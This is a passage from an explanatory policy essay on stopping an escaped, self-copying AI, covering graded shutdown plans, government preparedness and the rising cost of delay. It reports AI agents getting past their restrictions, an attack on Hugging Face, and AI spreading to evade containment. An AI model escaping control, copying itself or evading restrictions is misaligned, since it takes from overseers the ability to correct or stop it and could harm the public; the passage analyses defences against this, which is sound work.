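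Vermeer suggests that governments might combine the options, with a pulse as the last resort, but he doubts that this would be enough. Vox's *How to kill a rogue AI* (2026) quotes him saying that "people throw out these wild options as viable possibilities" without asking whether they would work. His scepticism applies to the worst case, an AI that has spread around the world. It has little bearing on an agent on ten rented servers, and Vermeer thinks that authorities who knew which machines to target would do better to cut the power to a data centre or region. He also concludes that countries that had planned together could use local and national measures that he excluded from his study.

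### A graded response

Gruetzemacher tries to match measures to types of incident. In an adversarial incident, an AI deliberately works against human control. An accidental one could begin when several systems interact too fast for people to supervise, even though none of them is trying to escape. The plan sets out measures for each type, using the three classes described at the start, which are numbered from 0 (the mildest) to 2.

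| Class | Adversarial incident | Accidental incident |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Watch more closely, isolate the system, or send other AI against it | Automatic kill switches, sealed environments and human approval for certain steps |
| 1 | Cut networks, deny the AI computing power and coordinate with other countries | Emergency shutdowns by regulators, divided national networks and limits on computing power |
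| 2 | Shut down power and production | Shut down systems in several countries at once and separate their infrastructure |

The measures for accidents are mostly Gruetzemacher's automatic circuit breakers. After one trips, people can restart the systems fairly soon, perhaps in a restricted "safe mode" at first. If a breaker fails, it should leave the system disconnected. Against an adversary, people would decide on each measure deliberately, with more senior officials approving the harsher ones, and would keep each measure in place until they had verified the threat was gone.

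It may be hard to tell an accident from an adversary during an incident. OpenAI's repair after the July outage was much like resetting a circuit breaker, which suits an accident, but the company's agents soon got past their restrictions again, as an adversary would. Gruetzemacher acknowledges that the plan doesn't explain how to tell the difference.

For adversarial incidents, the plan takes into account how capable the AI is and how deeply it has embedded itself in important systems. The most urgent case is a very capable AI that has just escaped and still depends on machines people can identify. Once it has spread to other systems, narrow measures may no longer reach it.

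Gruetzemacher also proposes that officials move up a class only when the incident's damage is about as large as the damage the new measures would do. This would prevent them from blacking out a country over a minor hack. But a newly escaped AI may have done almost no damage yet. If officials counted only the harm so far, the rule would limit them to the mildest measures at the time when stronger ones were most likely to work. The rule would make more sense if they also counted the harm they expected, but then they would have to agree on a forecast, and Gruetzemacher admits that high confidence may be hard to reach quickly.

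The plan also doesn't explain how countries would coordinate, although an AI that had spread widely would probably be running in several of them. It is more useful for sorting possible measures than as instructions an official could follow now.

### What governments have adopted

In a 2025 RAND report, Somani and colleagues recommend preparations that would have to come before any such plan. Governments and developers would agree on what loss of control means and which signs should count as evidence of it. Governments would also track large computing resources and consider requiring developers to report dangerous incidents. Developers would decide how staff should pass on a warning, then practise doing it. Somani and colleagues also recommend protected channels for whistleblowers, better security for model weights, and containment measures that developers can use quickly and adapt to the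 incident.

Some of this advice seems more useful after the events of 2026. A practised procedure for passing on warnings might have brought together what different OpenAI staff knew before the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's new 30-minute rule for alerts also resembles one of Gruetzemacher's circuit breakers.

Governments have done less. China added "artificial intelligence security" incidents to its National Emergency Response Plan in February 2025. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) reports that the plan lists them with earthquakes and infectious diseases as areas for "mass monitoring and prevention". This suggests that Chinese officials take the risk of an AI disaster seriously, but the listing alone doesn't establish who would shut down which machines.

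No government appears to have adopted a public plan with graduated steps for stopping a rogue AI. The EU has a reporting duty, Britain is still planning its response, and none of the relevant bills in the US Congress has passed. The American think tank CNAS (2025) argued that the Trump administration's emphasis on innovation did not remove the need to prepare for AI crises.

RAND's *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* may help explain the lack of American legislation. RAND asked 24 American experts to assess 11 kinds of legal and policy measures. They were not very optimistic about most of them, and became more sceptical over three rounds of questions. RAND concluded that comprehensive federal action was unlikely in the near term. But the experts answered in early 2025, well before the break-ins of 2026, and some might answer differently now.

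### How delay raises the cost of acting

The longer people take to agree, the further an AI that copies itself can spread. Reaching all its copies then requires a broader measure, which does more damage and needs more people's consent. The next table shows how this could affect the decision. It uses invented figures, including the earlier $10 trillion for a catastrophe. The last column gives the lowest chance of catastrophe that would justify the measure, calculated as before and assuming the measure is certain to work.

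| When people agree | Where the copies are | Measure, and who must agree | Cost | Chance of catastrophe needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hour | One data centre | Switch off the site; its operator | $20 million | 0.0002% |
| Second day | Several cloud providers in one country | Switch off their AI servers; one government and several firms | $20 billion | 0.2% |
| Second week | Unknown machines in many countries | Cut major networks; dozens of governments | $2 trillion | 20% |

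An official who put the chance of catastrophe at 5% should act in the first hour or on the second day, but not in the second week. The danger hasn't shrunk by then, but the only remaining measure is cutting the networks, which would cause losses too large to justify at 5%. If cutting them had only a 50% chance of stopping the AI, the official would need to put the chance of catastrophe at 40% or more to justify it.

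A country with only a few copies on its territory would lose as much from a network shutdown as a country with thousands. It might reasonably ask the others to shut down their networks first, or demand compensation.

However, two weeks of attacks would also produce evidence. If hospitals were failing worldwide, most officials might put the chance of catastrophe far above 20%, and agreement could come quickly. But it might still come too late, as it did for the players in Washington and as many participants feared in the "Robot Insurgency" exercise that Smith and colleagues describe.

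Delay does the most harm when an AI spreads quietly, because stopping it gets harder every day while the evidence stays about as weak as it was at the start. People who want more certainty before they act may not get it until the AI attacks.

Late action would be easier to take if it did less damage. Gruetzemacher recommends preparing supplies of food, medicine and power for an emergency shutdown, partly because leaders are more likely to order one if they expect people to get through it. If such preparations cut the cost of the network shutdown in the table from $2 trillion to $500 billion, the chance of catastrophe needed to justify it would fall from 20% to 5%. Gruetzemacher adds that credible preparations might deter an AI from resisting human control. Bostrom made a similar point earlier, that an AI's behaviour may depend on what it expects people to do.

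Acting early is cheaper, since a mistake then costs little, but frequent false alarms would become expensive. If a company had to pause a data centre once a week at $20 million a time, it would lose about $1 billion a year. That would be worthwhile for society if the pauses prevented a yearly risk of catastrophe of just over 0.01%. For a company worth $200 billion that counted only its own losses, the pauses would have to prevent a yearly risk of about 0.5% to be worthwhile. It would be tempted to raise the threshold for its alarms long before its losses reached $1 billion a year.
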